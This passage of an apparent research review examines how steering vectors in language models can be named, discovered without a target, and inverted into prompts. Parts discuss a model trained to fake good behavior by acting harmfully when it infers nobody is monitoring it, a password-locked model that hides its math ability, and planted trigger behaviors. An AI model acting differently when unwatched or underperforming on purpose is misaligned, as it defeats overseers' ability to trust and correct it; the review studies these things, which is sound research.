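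4. Steer the model with each component on ten general instructions, and have GPT-5.4 name the component from the steered and unsteered answers.
5. Have judges decide from the name whether the component is relevant to biomedical text.
6. Steer with each relevant component on 128 new instructions, and have a judge score from 0 to 2 how well each answer fits the name.
7. Keep components that average above 1.0, then have judges vote to remove duplicates.

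The autoencoder approximates each difference as

difference ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₁₆w₁₆

where the w's are the components' directions and the f's are weights that can't be negative. On average, only four weights are above zero.

The table shows how many components passed the filtering. For comparison, the researchers named and filtered 16 randomly chosen differences in the same way. Consistency is the average similarity between the concepts a judge found in different answers.

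| Model and layer | Components kept (of 16) | Random differences kept (of 16) | Consistency of the original vector | Average consistency of kept components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 4 | 3 | 0.185 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.205 | 0.329 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 2 | 1 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 4 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.406 |

In total, 14 of 64 components passed the filter, compared with 8 of 64 random differences. Part of the gain in consistency comes from the filter itself, because the random differences that passed were also more consistent than the original vector in three of the four cases.

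Hiramatsu and colleagues don't publish the components' individual scores, so the scoring shows only that each name averaged above the midpoint of the scale. The consistency test gives a better idea of how well the names fit, because its judge labeled answers to another set of instructions without seeing the names. For a Qwen component named "Clinical discussion of diseases and medical complications", the labels included liver cirrhosis ten times, diabetes eight times and cancer seven times, and nearly all the rest were about illness. "Medical treatment and procedure jargon" also fitted well, and one of its labels was "surgical pearl implantation". "Frames the topic in terms of research studies and findings" fitted less well. Many of its labels mentioned studies or evidence, but others mentioned Sudoku clues and a toy Shih Tzu.

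### What the filter does to style and tone

Hiramatsu and colleagues say they need the filter because some components may capture "subtle stylistic shifts, tonal variations, or pure noise". This makes sense if the goal is to find usable biomedical directions, but shifts of style and tone are also the effects people most often suspect are hard to describe.

Suppose one component makes answers slightly more cautious. GPT-5.4 might overlook this in ten answers and name something else. If it writes "slightly cautious tone", the relevance judges may reject the component because caution isn't a biomedical subject, so nobody measures how well the name fits. If the judges accept it, slightly cautious answers may still average below 1.0. The component is dropped in all three cases, although its description was correct in the second.

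The 50 missing components therefore don't amount to 50 failures of description. The 14 names also leave part of the vector undescribed. When the researchers passed their difference-of-means vectors through the autoencoders, 9 to 14 of the 16 components were active, and together they rebuilt the vectors closely (average cosine 0.96). In the biomedical case, only two to four of the active components had an accepted name.

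### Reading word probabilities

Answers are a noisy record of what a vector does, because each one contains only the words the model happened to sample. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked at the probabilities behind the words. They worked with individual neurons and with features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually describe from the input texts that activate them most. Their first alternative, VocabProj, converts a feature's direction v straight into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

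scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

where W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. Their second, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

To test a description, the researchers generated three sets of short texts, one with the described feature amplified and two with other, random features amplified. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49.2 percent of the time with descriptions based on inputs, 56.5 percent with VocabProj and 54.9 percent with TokenChange. Descriptions based on inputs better predicted which texts activate a feature. Combining the sources generally gave the best results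 on both tests, much as Ferrando and colleagues found for image features.

The two kinds of description can differ because features, like the steering vectors discussed earlier, can detect one thing and cause another. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features chosen for their effect on outputs steer much better than those that only respond to the right inputs. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched a Gemma model for a feature that would make it write Portuguese. Four submitted features whose activity correlated with Portuguese but which did not make the model write it on any of six test prompts.

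Both output-based methods also apply to steering vectors, and neither depends on a rare word appearing in an answer. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a list of tokens can't easily describe a feature that words don't naturally express, such as one that tracks position in the text. A vector that shortens sentences or moves the conclusion to the start would pose the same difficulty, though a describer who reads whole answers could notice either change.

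### What a describer can miss

Hiramatsu and colleagues named each component at a single strength, and the most visible effect can change with strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show how in a simplified language model, where steering with strength α gives each token z the probability

p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

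M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much more likely token z is in the examples with the behavior than in those without it. As α grows, most tokens that gain probability eventually lose it to the few with the highest M. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in real models.

In an invented example, a vector favors polite words (M = 1) and, more strongly, legal terms (M = 2), while M is 0 for everything else. Without steering, the next word is polite 5 percent of the time and legal 0.1 percent. At strength 2, these figures are 27 and 4 percent, so a describer would probably report politeness. At strength 6, they are 11 and 89 percent, and the obvious description is legal jargon, so the right description depends on the strength.

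Rare effects are easy to miss because the describer reads so few answers. If a behavior appears on 3.4 percent of prompts, as the harmful advice did in Kempf and colleagues' test, it has a 71 percent chance of appearing on none of ten randomly chosen prompts. Reading more text doesn't fully solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues planted 10 texts with an unusual combination of traits among 990 others, language models found the pattern only when the texts were shuffled into certain orders.

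A describer may also report only the most obvious differences. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model whose fine-tuning had led it to assume that its user was a woman. Both of their methods reported real side effects of the training, namely shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition. Neither reported the assumption, largely because few of the prompts were likely to reveal it. A vector that affects only conversations about relationships, for example, would be just as hard to describe from answers about cooking.

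Short outputs can also fail to show a vector's long-range effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues at 25. Texts this short can't show whether a vector makes a story return to its opening image or makes a model less patient over a long conversation.

Finally, strong steering damages text, and a describer can mistake the damage for the vector's content. Hiramatsu and colleagues' vectors were 0.8 or 1.0 times as long as a typical activation, which is strong by the standards of the introspection experiments. Their judge's labels include "repetitive gibberish text", and one of the names that passed the filter is "Pseudo-medical anatomy/pathology jargon". Perhaps the component stands for fake medicine, or perhaps for medicine, and the model could no longer write about it sensibly. Steering at half the strength would help decide between these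 explanations. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, uses two other safeguards. It steers in both directions, and it counts an effect only if it appears both when the model always picks the most likely word and when it samples at random.

### Agreement with a judge and the round trip

A high score from a judge means that a name is true of the steered answers, which is a fairly easy test to pass. "Medical disease terminology" would fit answers that are also curt, alarming and ungrammatical, and it would fit the answers from several different medical vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, a choice among three sets, is somewhat harder, but two of the sets come from random features, so even a vague description can be enough.

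The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) considers tests of whether a description predicts a feature's effect on outputs to be the most rigorous kind. Both studies ran such tests, but neither gave its descriptions to the unsteered model as instructions, as a behavioral round trip requires. The round trip is harder to pass because the description has to produce the behavior, and the new answers will lack anything important it leaves out.

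The judge is still useful in a round trip because it can score both the prompted and the steered answers against the name. If the prompted answers fit the name poorly, the model has failed to follow the instruction, and the name may still be accurate.

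## Can behaviors found without a chosen target be named?

Most of the vectors discussed so far were built for a target that someone could already put into words, so it isn't surprising that many of them can be described. Vectors found without a chosen target are a better place to look for effects that can't be described. Several methods find such vectors by searching for directions that change a model strongly, and researchers ask what the directions do only afterwards.

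### Searching for any large change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector v at an early layer and measure how much it changes the activations at a later one. Training adjusts v to maximize

Σ over prompts (Σ over tokens |z(v) − z(0)|^p)^(1/q), with |v| = R

where z(v) is the later activation at a token with the vector added and z(0) is the activation without it. The length R is fixed because otherwise v could cause a larger change just by growing. The exponent p is usually 2, and higher values concentrate the change on a few tokens. With a single prompt, q affects only how smoothly training runs. To find more vectors, Mack and Turner start again from other random points, often requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

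Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. If the vector's length, R, is too small, the vector does nothing, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the tested prompts, some length in between gave fluent and varied answers. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the model's normal answer.

People still influence what the search finds, because they choose the prompts. Mack later reported that, with ten or more prompts, a newer version of the method tends to find vectors for the prompts' most salient concept. A search on arithmetic problems will therefore mostly find ways of handling arithmetic, and the person who wrote the problems can probably name many of those.

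### The reasoning vector

The clearest success came from Qwen-1.8B, a small base model (one trained only to continue text). The prompt showed an example problem with only its answer, followed by "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" Without steering, the model gave only an answer, like the example, and was right on 11 percent of similar problems. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, seven made the model write out its working, and one of those seven raised accuracy to 63 percent.

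Mack and Turner named the behavior by reading the answers. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed 80, then gave an explanation that reached the correct answer, 99. Accuracy on new problems was a fairly good check on the name, because a vector that only made the model sound thoughtful wouldn't have improved accuracy.

Later results suggest that "reasoning" may be too broad. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replace the training with a linear approximation. They look for the directions that maximize

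|Jv|, with |v| = 1

where J is the matrix of derivatives showing how small changes at the early layer affect the later one. This takes only about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a post about the same method, describes a vector that raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on such problems from 6 to 90 percent. But on hard word problems, the same vector lowered accuracy from 79 to 68 percent.

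According to the post, the vector may just help the model parse the "a=…, b=…" format, since the model already multiplies correctly 97.5 percent of the time when asked directly. The drop on word problems might also come from using a steering strength tuned for the other format. Until someone tests more strengths, "work out a and b before multiplying" is a safer description than "reason step by step".

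Neither post tests the description by prompting the unsteered model with it. This test would be awkward here because base models often don't follow instructions. A worked example would probably produce the behavior, but it would demonstrate the behavior rather than describe it.

### Minecraft and wolves

Mack and Turner also trained 32 vectors on a single question to Qwen-14B-Chat, a larger model that does follow instructions. Most only made it reword its usual answer, but one made it answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. To check this name, they asked the steered model other questions that could be about the game or real life, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, and it answered all of them as if they were about the game.

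One of these questions came close to testing whether words could reproduce the vector's effect. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. The unsteered model, asked how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, correctly recommended bones. Adding "in Minecraft" to the question reproduced the setting but not the mistake. Mack and Turner conclude that the vector somewhat disrupts the model's knowledge, so this difference between vector and prompt isn't evidence that part of the behavior can't be described.

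### Blends, and a behavior the search missed

In another experiment, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the same kind of arithmetic problem but to respond with one of two fixed phrases when certain numbers appeared. One phrase was about loving cheese. They then trained 100 vectors on each model, using a problem that triggered neither phrase. In each model, one to three of the vectors made the model respond with each phrase.

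Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal working, but some produced strange blends. In one, which Mack and Turner called "Mystery Reasoning", the answer began with information about two suspects, correctly gave a as 11 and b as 9, and then listed clues such as a red shirt and a white hat. In "Botanical Reasoning", a became a type of citrus fruit.

These are the best candidates in the post for effects that are hard to describe. A reader couldn't predict the answers from the nicknames, but might be able to from a longer description, such as "solve the problem as if the numbers were evidence in a detective story". The post shows only one answer for each blend, so it isn't clear whether the vectors have a consistent effect to describe.

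The search also failed to find a third planted behavior. The model was supposed to swap addition and multiplication in part of its working when the first number came from 4+2. Mack and Turner tried many settings without finding a vector for this, even though the behavior can be described in one sentence.

### Naming many vectors

Mack's newer method, deep causal transcoding, makes discovery much faster. It approximates everything between the two layers with a small network:

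change at the later layer ≈ α₁σ(v₁·v)u₁ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·v)uₘ

Each vₖ is a candidate steering vector, uₖ is the direction of the change it causes, and αₖ sets the size of that change. The version that worked best uses σ(x) = eˣ − 1. It can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters.

Reading the outputs of 512 vectors takes much longer, so Mack mostly ranked them by their scores on a task chosen in advance. In one test, he used a model that other researchers had trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. The best vector raised the model's accuracy without the password from 3 to 23 percent, compared with 65 percent with the password. This shows that the vector is useful, but the other 511 still have no descriptions.

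*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, another post, tries to name everything it finds. Its author fine-tuned Qwen1.5-14B 20 times, rewarding answers that differed from the original model's and penalizing uncertain predictions to keep the model from producing gibberish. Averaging the activation differences between each fine-tuned model and the original gave 20 steering vectors. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared outputs on 96 new prompts and wrote six summaries of how each fine-tuned model differed from the original, and six more for each vector.

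The author considers five of the 20 vectors interpretable. Three of these steered the model cleanly, and the author named them "follow-up question", "empathy" and "preachiness". For the first, the author counted question marks, which became more frequent as the steering strength increased. For the other two, Gemini compared unlabeled steered and unsteered answers. The names matched the steered behavior over a limited range of strengths, beyond which the text deteriorated.

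The other 15 vectors may also be describable. The author picked the five because their summaries closely matched those of the fine-tuned models they came from. A vector could have a clear effect of its own and still fail this test. For example, one fine-tuned model was rude almost everywhere, a behavior that already had a name, but its vector didn't reproduce the rudeness.

### One word for every style

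In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) look for styles that a model already varies between. They sample 30 answers to one prompt, average the activations over each answer, and use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the averages differ most. They then steer both ways along each direction and ask a small Llama model to name, in exactly one word, the main stylistic difference between the two resulting texts.

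With 20 prompts, this gives 40 directions, and every one gets a name because the judge has no option for "no clear difference." For Qwen3.5-4B, people rated the names "mostly accurate" or "highly accurate" 75.6 percent of the time. That is encouraging for style, which the steered models in earlier experiments had difficulty reporting. But the ratings were compared only with the midpoint of the scale. A stricter test would have shown people the same texts with names from other directions, since many pairs of texts differ a little in formality and a name that mentions it could seem accurate for the wrong pair.

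In a separate test, eight people listed the styles they would like to control for each prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the names matched one of their requests, compared with 35.3 percent for an older DeepSeek model. Mallavarapu and Gu think the DeepSeek figure is lower because that model's answers vary mainly in structure and format. But a direction that adds bullet points is easy to describe, even if nobody asked for it. Mallavarapu and Gu also warn that the judge may choose an approximate word when it lacks a better one. A full sentence would often solve that problem, but their procedure doesn't allow one.

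### Reversing the vector

Changing a vector's sign is an easy way to test a name that seems to have an opposite. Gemini described one of the 20 vectors in *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* as adding a third character to the conversation. When the author subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the model reliably wrote poetic, alliterative text. The author suspects that the vector mixes two behaviors, one of which appears only in the negative direction. The name may still be accurate for the positive direction, but it doesn't describe what the vector as a whole does.

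A name based on how a vector was made can also be wrong. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* examines a model trained to fake good behavior. In role-play scenarios, it chooses a harmful action if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it and a harmless one otherwise. The creators of this test had made a contrastive vector that they hoped would control the choice. Both adding and subtracting it made such models choose harmful actions, so it couldn't simply represent harmful as opposed to harmless choices. Perhaps either change stopped the models from detecting that they were being monitored.

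The post's vectors were instead trained on single prompts where the model had chosen the harmless action. Adding the best vector switched 93.4 percent of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4 percent of harmful choices to harmless ones. This fits the name much better, though not perfectly, because adding the vector also switched 15.9 percent of choices that were already harmful. At later layers, one vector reversed the model's answer on every prompt. "Choose the other option" describes that effect well, but a name based on the training objective would be wrong about half the time if the model's original choices were evenly split between harmless and harmful.

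### What the published names leave out

None of these studies measures how often a discovered effect has no good description. The researchers were mostly looking for interesting or useful behaviors, so they had good reason to show the vectors they could name.

| Search | Vectors | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Mack and Turner, arithmetic | 32 | 7 produced step-by-step working |
| Mack and Turner, one question to a larger model | 32 | Discussed 4, most others reworded the usual answer |
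| *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* | 20 | 5 interpretable, 3 of them cleanly steerable |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | 40 | All named, 75.6% of ratings favorable |

If a search finds 32 vectors and the write-up names seven, those counts don't show what share of the consistent effects lack a name. The share could be zero, if the other 25 vectors have no consistent effect, or as high as 25/32 (78 percent), if all 25 have consistent effects that nobody can describe.

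Some unnamed vectors may have no behavior to name, even if they cause a large change inside the model. *Power Steering* measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities and found that a large change sometimes meant only different formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by a normal answer.

### A fair count

For a fair count, researchers would choose the prompts, the number of vectors and the rule for setting their length before the search begins, and would keep every vector the search finds. They would count adding a vector and subtracting it as separate cases, since the two can have different effects. They would group vectors with nearly the same effect, so that seven vectors that all produce step-by-step working would not count as seven successes.

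The next step is to measure whether each group has a consistent effect, without using words. A judge could see several answers steered by one vector and then try to pick out that vector's answer to a new prompt from answers steered by vectors in other groups:

coherence = share of new prompts on which the judge picks the right answer

With ten answers to choose from, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The new prompts should cover different topics, and the outputs need a separate fluency check because gibberish can also be easy to recognize. This judge never has to name the effect, unlike the one in Hiramatsu and colleagues' consistency test, so an effect that is hard to describe can still score well.

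Describers would then try to name every group, and they could answer "no consistent difference". Every description would go through the round-trip test. The report would list the groups whose descriptions failed, with their coherence scores and sample outputs. Groups with high coherence but no working description would be the candidates for ineffable effects.

The describers' failures on discovered vectors have to be compared with their failures on the positive controls, which are vectors made from hidden instructions. If they fail on 30 percent of both, the failures are no evidence that any discovered vector is impossible to describe in words.

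## Can a search turn a vector back into an instruction?

When nobody can name what a steering vector does, a program can search for text with a similar effect. It records the model's activations under steering, then tries strings until one produces similar activations without the vector. Researchers call this inversion. If the string also reproduces the steered behavior, anyone can get that behavior by typing the string, though they may not understand it.

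### The nearest text is the original question

Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, and they also searched for one. They steered three small models with "evil" persona vectors and ran an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt one token at a time. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose activation matches. The algorithm recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

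The researchers then took the nearest token at each position anyway, and mostly got the original prompt back. When they asked a steered Llama-3.2-1B how to get ahead in a career quickly, it recommended sabotaging people. The text nearest to its steered activations was the same question, which produces ordinary advice without the vector.

The text with the closest activations can miss the behavior entirely. The vector moves each activation by less than the distance to any other token, so the nearest text is still the original prompt. The algorithm also assumes that the hidden prompt is as long as the original, so it could never have found the question with an instruction added.

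### Matching at a few positions

Batuhan Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, drops both requirements. The search may add 20 tokens after the question, and it accepts an imperfect match. It compares activations only at the few tokens that the chat format places between the question and the answer. These tokens are the same for every question.

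To set the target, Akar runs the question alone, adds the vector at those positions in four layers, and records the resulting activations t. For a question x followed by a string s, the loss is

loss(s) = Σ |a(x + s) − t|²

where a is the unsteered model's activation and the sum runs over the four layers and the matched positions. The search starts from 20 dummy tokens and, for 250 steps, uses gradients to propose single-token replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

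The main test used a difference-of-means vector for answering in German, at strength 2. A language-detection program checked whether the answers were in German, and repetitive text didn't count. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. A "shared" string is one the search fitted to 20 questions at once.

| What the model received | Questions | Answers in German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The vector, at the matched positions | 30 | 90.0 |
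| A separate string for each question | 30 | 86.7 |
| One shared string | The 20 used in the search | 90.0 |
| One shared string | 30 new | 73.3 |
| Shared string, rewritten midway by GPT-5.5 | 30 new | 96.7 |
| Shared string, rewritten midway by Llama-3.1-8B | 30 new | 83.3 |

The separate strings did nearly as well as the vector. Three other small models reached 96.7 to 100 percent with them. Activations also seem to be a better target for the search than the words of an answer. When Akar searched instead for strings that made one fixed German opening likely, Gemma answered in German only 36.7 percent of the time, though a different opening might have worked better. The strings matched the vector less closely for the only other behavior in the thesis.

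To turn a string back into a vector, Akar subtracted the activations without the string from those with it, and averaged the differences over the 30 questions. This gave the averaged vector mentioned near the beginning, which made Gemma answer most questions in German. Converting a vector to a string and back therefore preserves something that causes German answers. The language detector doesn't measure whether it also preserves other effects a German vector might have, such as making answers shorter or stiffer.

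### Why did rewriting help?

Such a search mostly produces unreadable strings. To get readable ones, Akar stopped the shared search halfway, used a larger model to rewrite the string as coherent text of the same length, and then continued the search from the new text. This step raised the score on new questions from 73.3 to 96.7 percent.

The rewritten strings also worked better on other models. Gemma-2-9B, which wasn't used in the search, answered in German 5.0 percent of the time with the original shared string and every time with either rewritten string. The first figure comes from the 20 questions used in the search and the second from the 30 new ones, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the new questions were, if anything, harder for the original string, and the choice of questions probably explains little of such a large gap.

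Puzzlingly, the rewritten strings didn't match the activations clearly better. The loss jumped when the search switched to the new text, fell again as the search continued, and ended about where it would have without the rewriting. Akar suggests that the fresh start helped the search explore. That may be right, but a better search would normally reach a lower loss.

Part of the answer may be that the loss is computed on the 20 questions used in the search. On those, the score rose only from 90 to 95 percent, which is one more German answer. Nearly all of the improvement was on new questions, which the loss doesn't measure. A phrase that means something to the model is more likely to work on new questions than an odd string of tokens, which can fit the 20 without working on others.

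The loss also covers only a few positions. The model can still attend to the string while it generates its answer, so a clear phrase may keep influencing the answer in ways the matched positions don't reflect. Two strings with the same loss could therefore have quite different effects. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention earlier work consistent with this, in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural ones often took different pathways through a model's layers.

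### Did the rewriter guess the task?

A half-finished string that pushes a model toward German may well contain German words. GPT-5.5 could have noticed them and written something like "answer in German". That would explain why the result worked so well on Gemma-2-9B, since a plain instruction doesn't depend on one model's activations. It would also be a success for description, but the success would come from GPT-5.5 interpreting the string, and only indirectly from the match in activations.

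The results of rewriting at the end make this harder to judge. When Akar asked for a rewrite only after the last step of the search, GPT-5.5's text gave 70.0 percent German and Llama-3.1-8B's gave 0.0 percent. If Llama had identified the task from the halfway string, it should have had at least as good a chance with the finished one. Perhaps the second half of the search repaired a poor halfway rewrite. The difference between Llama's two results could also be chance, because each run called the rewriter only once.

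These end-of-search rewrites are also the only texts here that are sure to be readable. After a halfway rewrite, the search can replace tokens for another 125 steps, and nothing in the loss penalizes ungrammatical text. The 96.7 percent may therefore come from a string that is only partly readable.

Starting the search from a meaningful instruction made little difference. Akar began another run from "Please answer in German" instead of the dummy tokens, with a separate string for each question. Gemma-2-2B again finished at 86.7 percent, Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 100 percent, and two Qwen models finished slightly lower than they had from the dummy tokens. Akar concludes that the search doesn't keep the tokens coherent with one another.

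So starting the search from a perfect description of the target didn't help, and the search may even have made the prompt worse. The thesis doesn't report how often the models answer in German when given the plain, unaltered instruction, which would have served as a positive control. Most chat models follow such a request almost every time. If these models do too, the instruction was a better prompt than most of the strings the search produced, and the loss still led the search away from it.

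Having the same model rewrite a string fitted to a random vector would help show what the rewriter contributed. If the rewrite also included a request for German, the task must have come from somewhere other than the vector.

### Prompts that sit next to the wrong words

A search over tokens is slow and limited. An alternative, which Akar also tried, is to let the added embeddings take any values and then replace each one with the nearest token in the vocabulary. Before this replacement, twenty free embeddings made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 96.7 percent of questions at strength 1, compared with 53.3 percent for separate strings of real tokens. The string of nearest tokens produced no German.

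The problem is an old one. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the words nearest to a trained prompt can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts, which are the soft prompts of earlier sections, for five classification tasks in GPT-2, and added a term that pulled each prompt toward a text of their choice:

loss = task loss + γ · (squared distance from the text's embeddings) / (number of tokens)

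The constant γ sets the strength of the pull. The researchers used 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. On average, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94 percent, while accuracy on the task fell by less than 2 percent.

One of these prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, even though its nearest words were an instruction to write down the conclusion that follows from two facts. Another, whose nearest words were a line of computer code, rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt.

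The most telling comparison used correct definitions of the tasks. When Khashabi and colleagues pulled the prompts toward these definitions, the prompts lost about as much accuracy as when they were pulled toward irrelevant text.

They give two reasons. First, infinitely many points have the same token as their nearest neighbor, so each text has a region around it. Second, a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so prompts within that region can do very different things. When they forced a prompt toward an unrelated text, larger models lost even less accuracy than smaller ones.

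The study shows that the nearest words are not evidence on their own. It doesn't show that they are always wrong, because these prompts were deliberately misleading. Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether there is a better way to read such prompts or whether it is "inherently impossible" to explain them in human language. InSPEcT has since recovered recognizable tasks from soft prompts by patching, which makes impossibility less likely. Akar's strings at least avoid the problem of misleading nearest words, because the model processes the actual tokens at every step of the search.

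### Rebuilding a vector from its words

The words nearest to a vector can be relevant and still leave out what makes it work. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied vectors that make a model perform small tasks. They found a small set of attention heads that mattered most across many tasks. For each task, they showed the model examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and summed the average outputs of those heads. Adding the resulting function vector to a prompt without examples made the model perform the task.

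The researchers then converted each vector directly into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The vector for plurals favored "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the one for capital cities favored "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The vector for translating English into French gave meaningless fragments.

To test how much of the task these words capture, Todd and colleagues trained a new vector to match only the original vector's word probabilities. The table shows how often the model performed the task correctly with the new vector.

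| Task | Original vector (%) | Rebuilt from the top 100 words (%) | Rebuilt from the whole vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalizing a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital city | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The rebuilt vectors matched the top 100 words almost perfectly, so the failures don't come from a poor fit. A list of capitals shows what kind of word to produce, but not that it should be the capital of the country just mentioned. For capital cities, the vector rebuilt from the whole vocabulary did worse than the one rebuilt from 100 words, though both results varied a lot between runs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes similar cases in newer models, where function vectors steer well but decoding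 them into words works poorly.

A task can be easy to describe even when its vector's top words are gibberish. For example, "translate into French" is a complete description of one such vector. The word list fails because it can contain only outputs, while the task is a relation between input and output. Many steering targets are such relations, including "disagree with the user" and "answer more briefly than usual".

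### Searching for readable text

Newer methods build readability into the search. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why ordinary searches produce gibberish. A search that only tries to make a given answer likely has a huge number of solutions, and very few of them are sentences that a person would write. They therefore look for prompts that are likely in themselves as well:

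minimize −log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt)

The second term is the language model's estimate of how natural the prompt is. Adding it to a standard token search still produced prompts that were much less fluent than real questions, so the researchers used random sampling. They started from a question written by a model trained to read backward from the answer, then inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, accepting or rejecting each change based on both terms.

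One test used a small Llama model and answers to factual questions. The sampled prompts were the most fluent of any method, and they made the answers only slightly less likely than the real questions did. A plain token search found prompts that made the answers more likely than the real questions did, but their text was far from natural.

The same term could go into an activation search:

minimize loss(s) − λ log P(s)

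where λ sets how much fluency counts. This would have kept Akar's search from breaking up a good sentence. It wouldn't guarantee a correct description, however. As Nando Tezoh and colleagues point out, when Melamed and McCabe added a fluency term to their own search, the prompts became fluent but bore little resemblance to the originals.

*ContextBench* (2025) can be used to compare such methods. One of its tasks is to write fluent text that strongly activates a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature, drawn from a set of 205 in Gemma and Llama models. Some of these features respond to single tokens. Others respond to a quality of a whole paragraph, such as being in French, and are closer to a steering vector for style. But text that activates a feature shows what the feature detects, which can differ from the feature's effect on the model's output.

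A trained translator avoids the search. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that their translations of soft prompts kept 32 percent of the original performance, compared with 13 percent for InSPEcT's descriptions. The true task descriptions, used as prompts, did only a little better than the translations, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat the true description. Most of the loss therefore comes from replacing the soft prompt with a short description, even an accurate one. The researchers suspect that a soft prompt also holds information about how to solve the task, which their translator never learned to express.

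The translations also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company, and scored higher there than on the original Llama model. InSPEcT's texts did worse on GPT-4o-mini than a generic prompt with no information about the task. If a text also works on an unrelated model, its effect is more likely to come from its meaning. This isn't certain, because unreadable prompts and machine-only synonyms like "lack" can transfer too.

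### A working string that describes nothing

German is an unusually easy target for a search, because any German text is an example of it. If the search found a fluent German sentence about the weather, placing that sentence after an English question might well make the model answer in German, and it could work on many questions and on larger models. The sentence would pass the round trip and every readability check without containing an instruction or mentioning a language. A reader who knows German could guess its effect, but only by recognizing the sentence as an example of German.

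If the target is less familiar, a reader might not recognize it in the text a search finds. Suppose a search found a sentence about the weather that made a model more patient. This would prove that ordinary text can produce the behavior, which rules out the simplest kind of ineffability, where no text works at all. But someone would still have to read the model's answers to learn that they had become more patient.

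## What does a failure to verbalize show?

A failed search for a text that produces a behavior proves much less than a successful one, which proves that text can produce it. Calling a target ineffable means that no readable description up to some length works, and nobody can try them all. Even a vocabulary of 2,000 common words allows about 10⁶⁶ sequences of 20 words. Most of these aren't sentences, but the ones that are would still be too many to search.

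### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a readable description passes the round-trip test, the target isn't ineffable for that model at that tolerance, no matter how many other describers fail. But the best of 1,000 candidates may have done well by luck, so it should be retested on new prompts. A pass also doesn't show what the vector represents inside the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* warns against that inference because many different vectors have the same effect on behavior.

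A failure shows only that one describer, asked in one way, didn't find a working text. If a small model fails in 1,000 attempts, the target is probably ineffable for that model, but a better describer might still succeed. To show that nobody could describe the target, a researcher has to rule out the other explanations for the failure, most of which predict something that ineffability doesn't.

### Vectors with no consistent effect

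Some vectors may have no stable effect to describe. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested them on questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behavior, and measured

m = logit(answer with the behavior) − logit(answer without it)

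effect = m with the vector − m without it

The steering vectors had the intended effect on average, but they made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviors.

In a master's thesis on the same data, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that between 29 and 43 percent of the questions moved the wrong way. The figure was 9.5 to 22.5 percent for the six most steerable behaviors and around half for the six least steerable. For the least steerable behaviors, even the average effect was negative with some training prompts.

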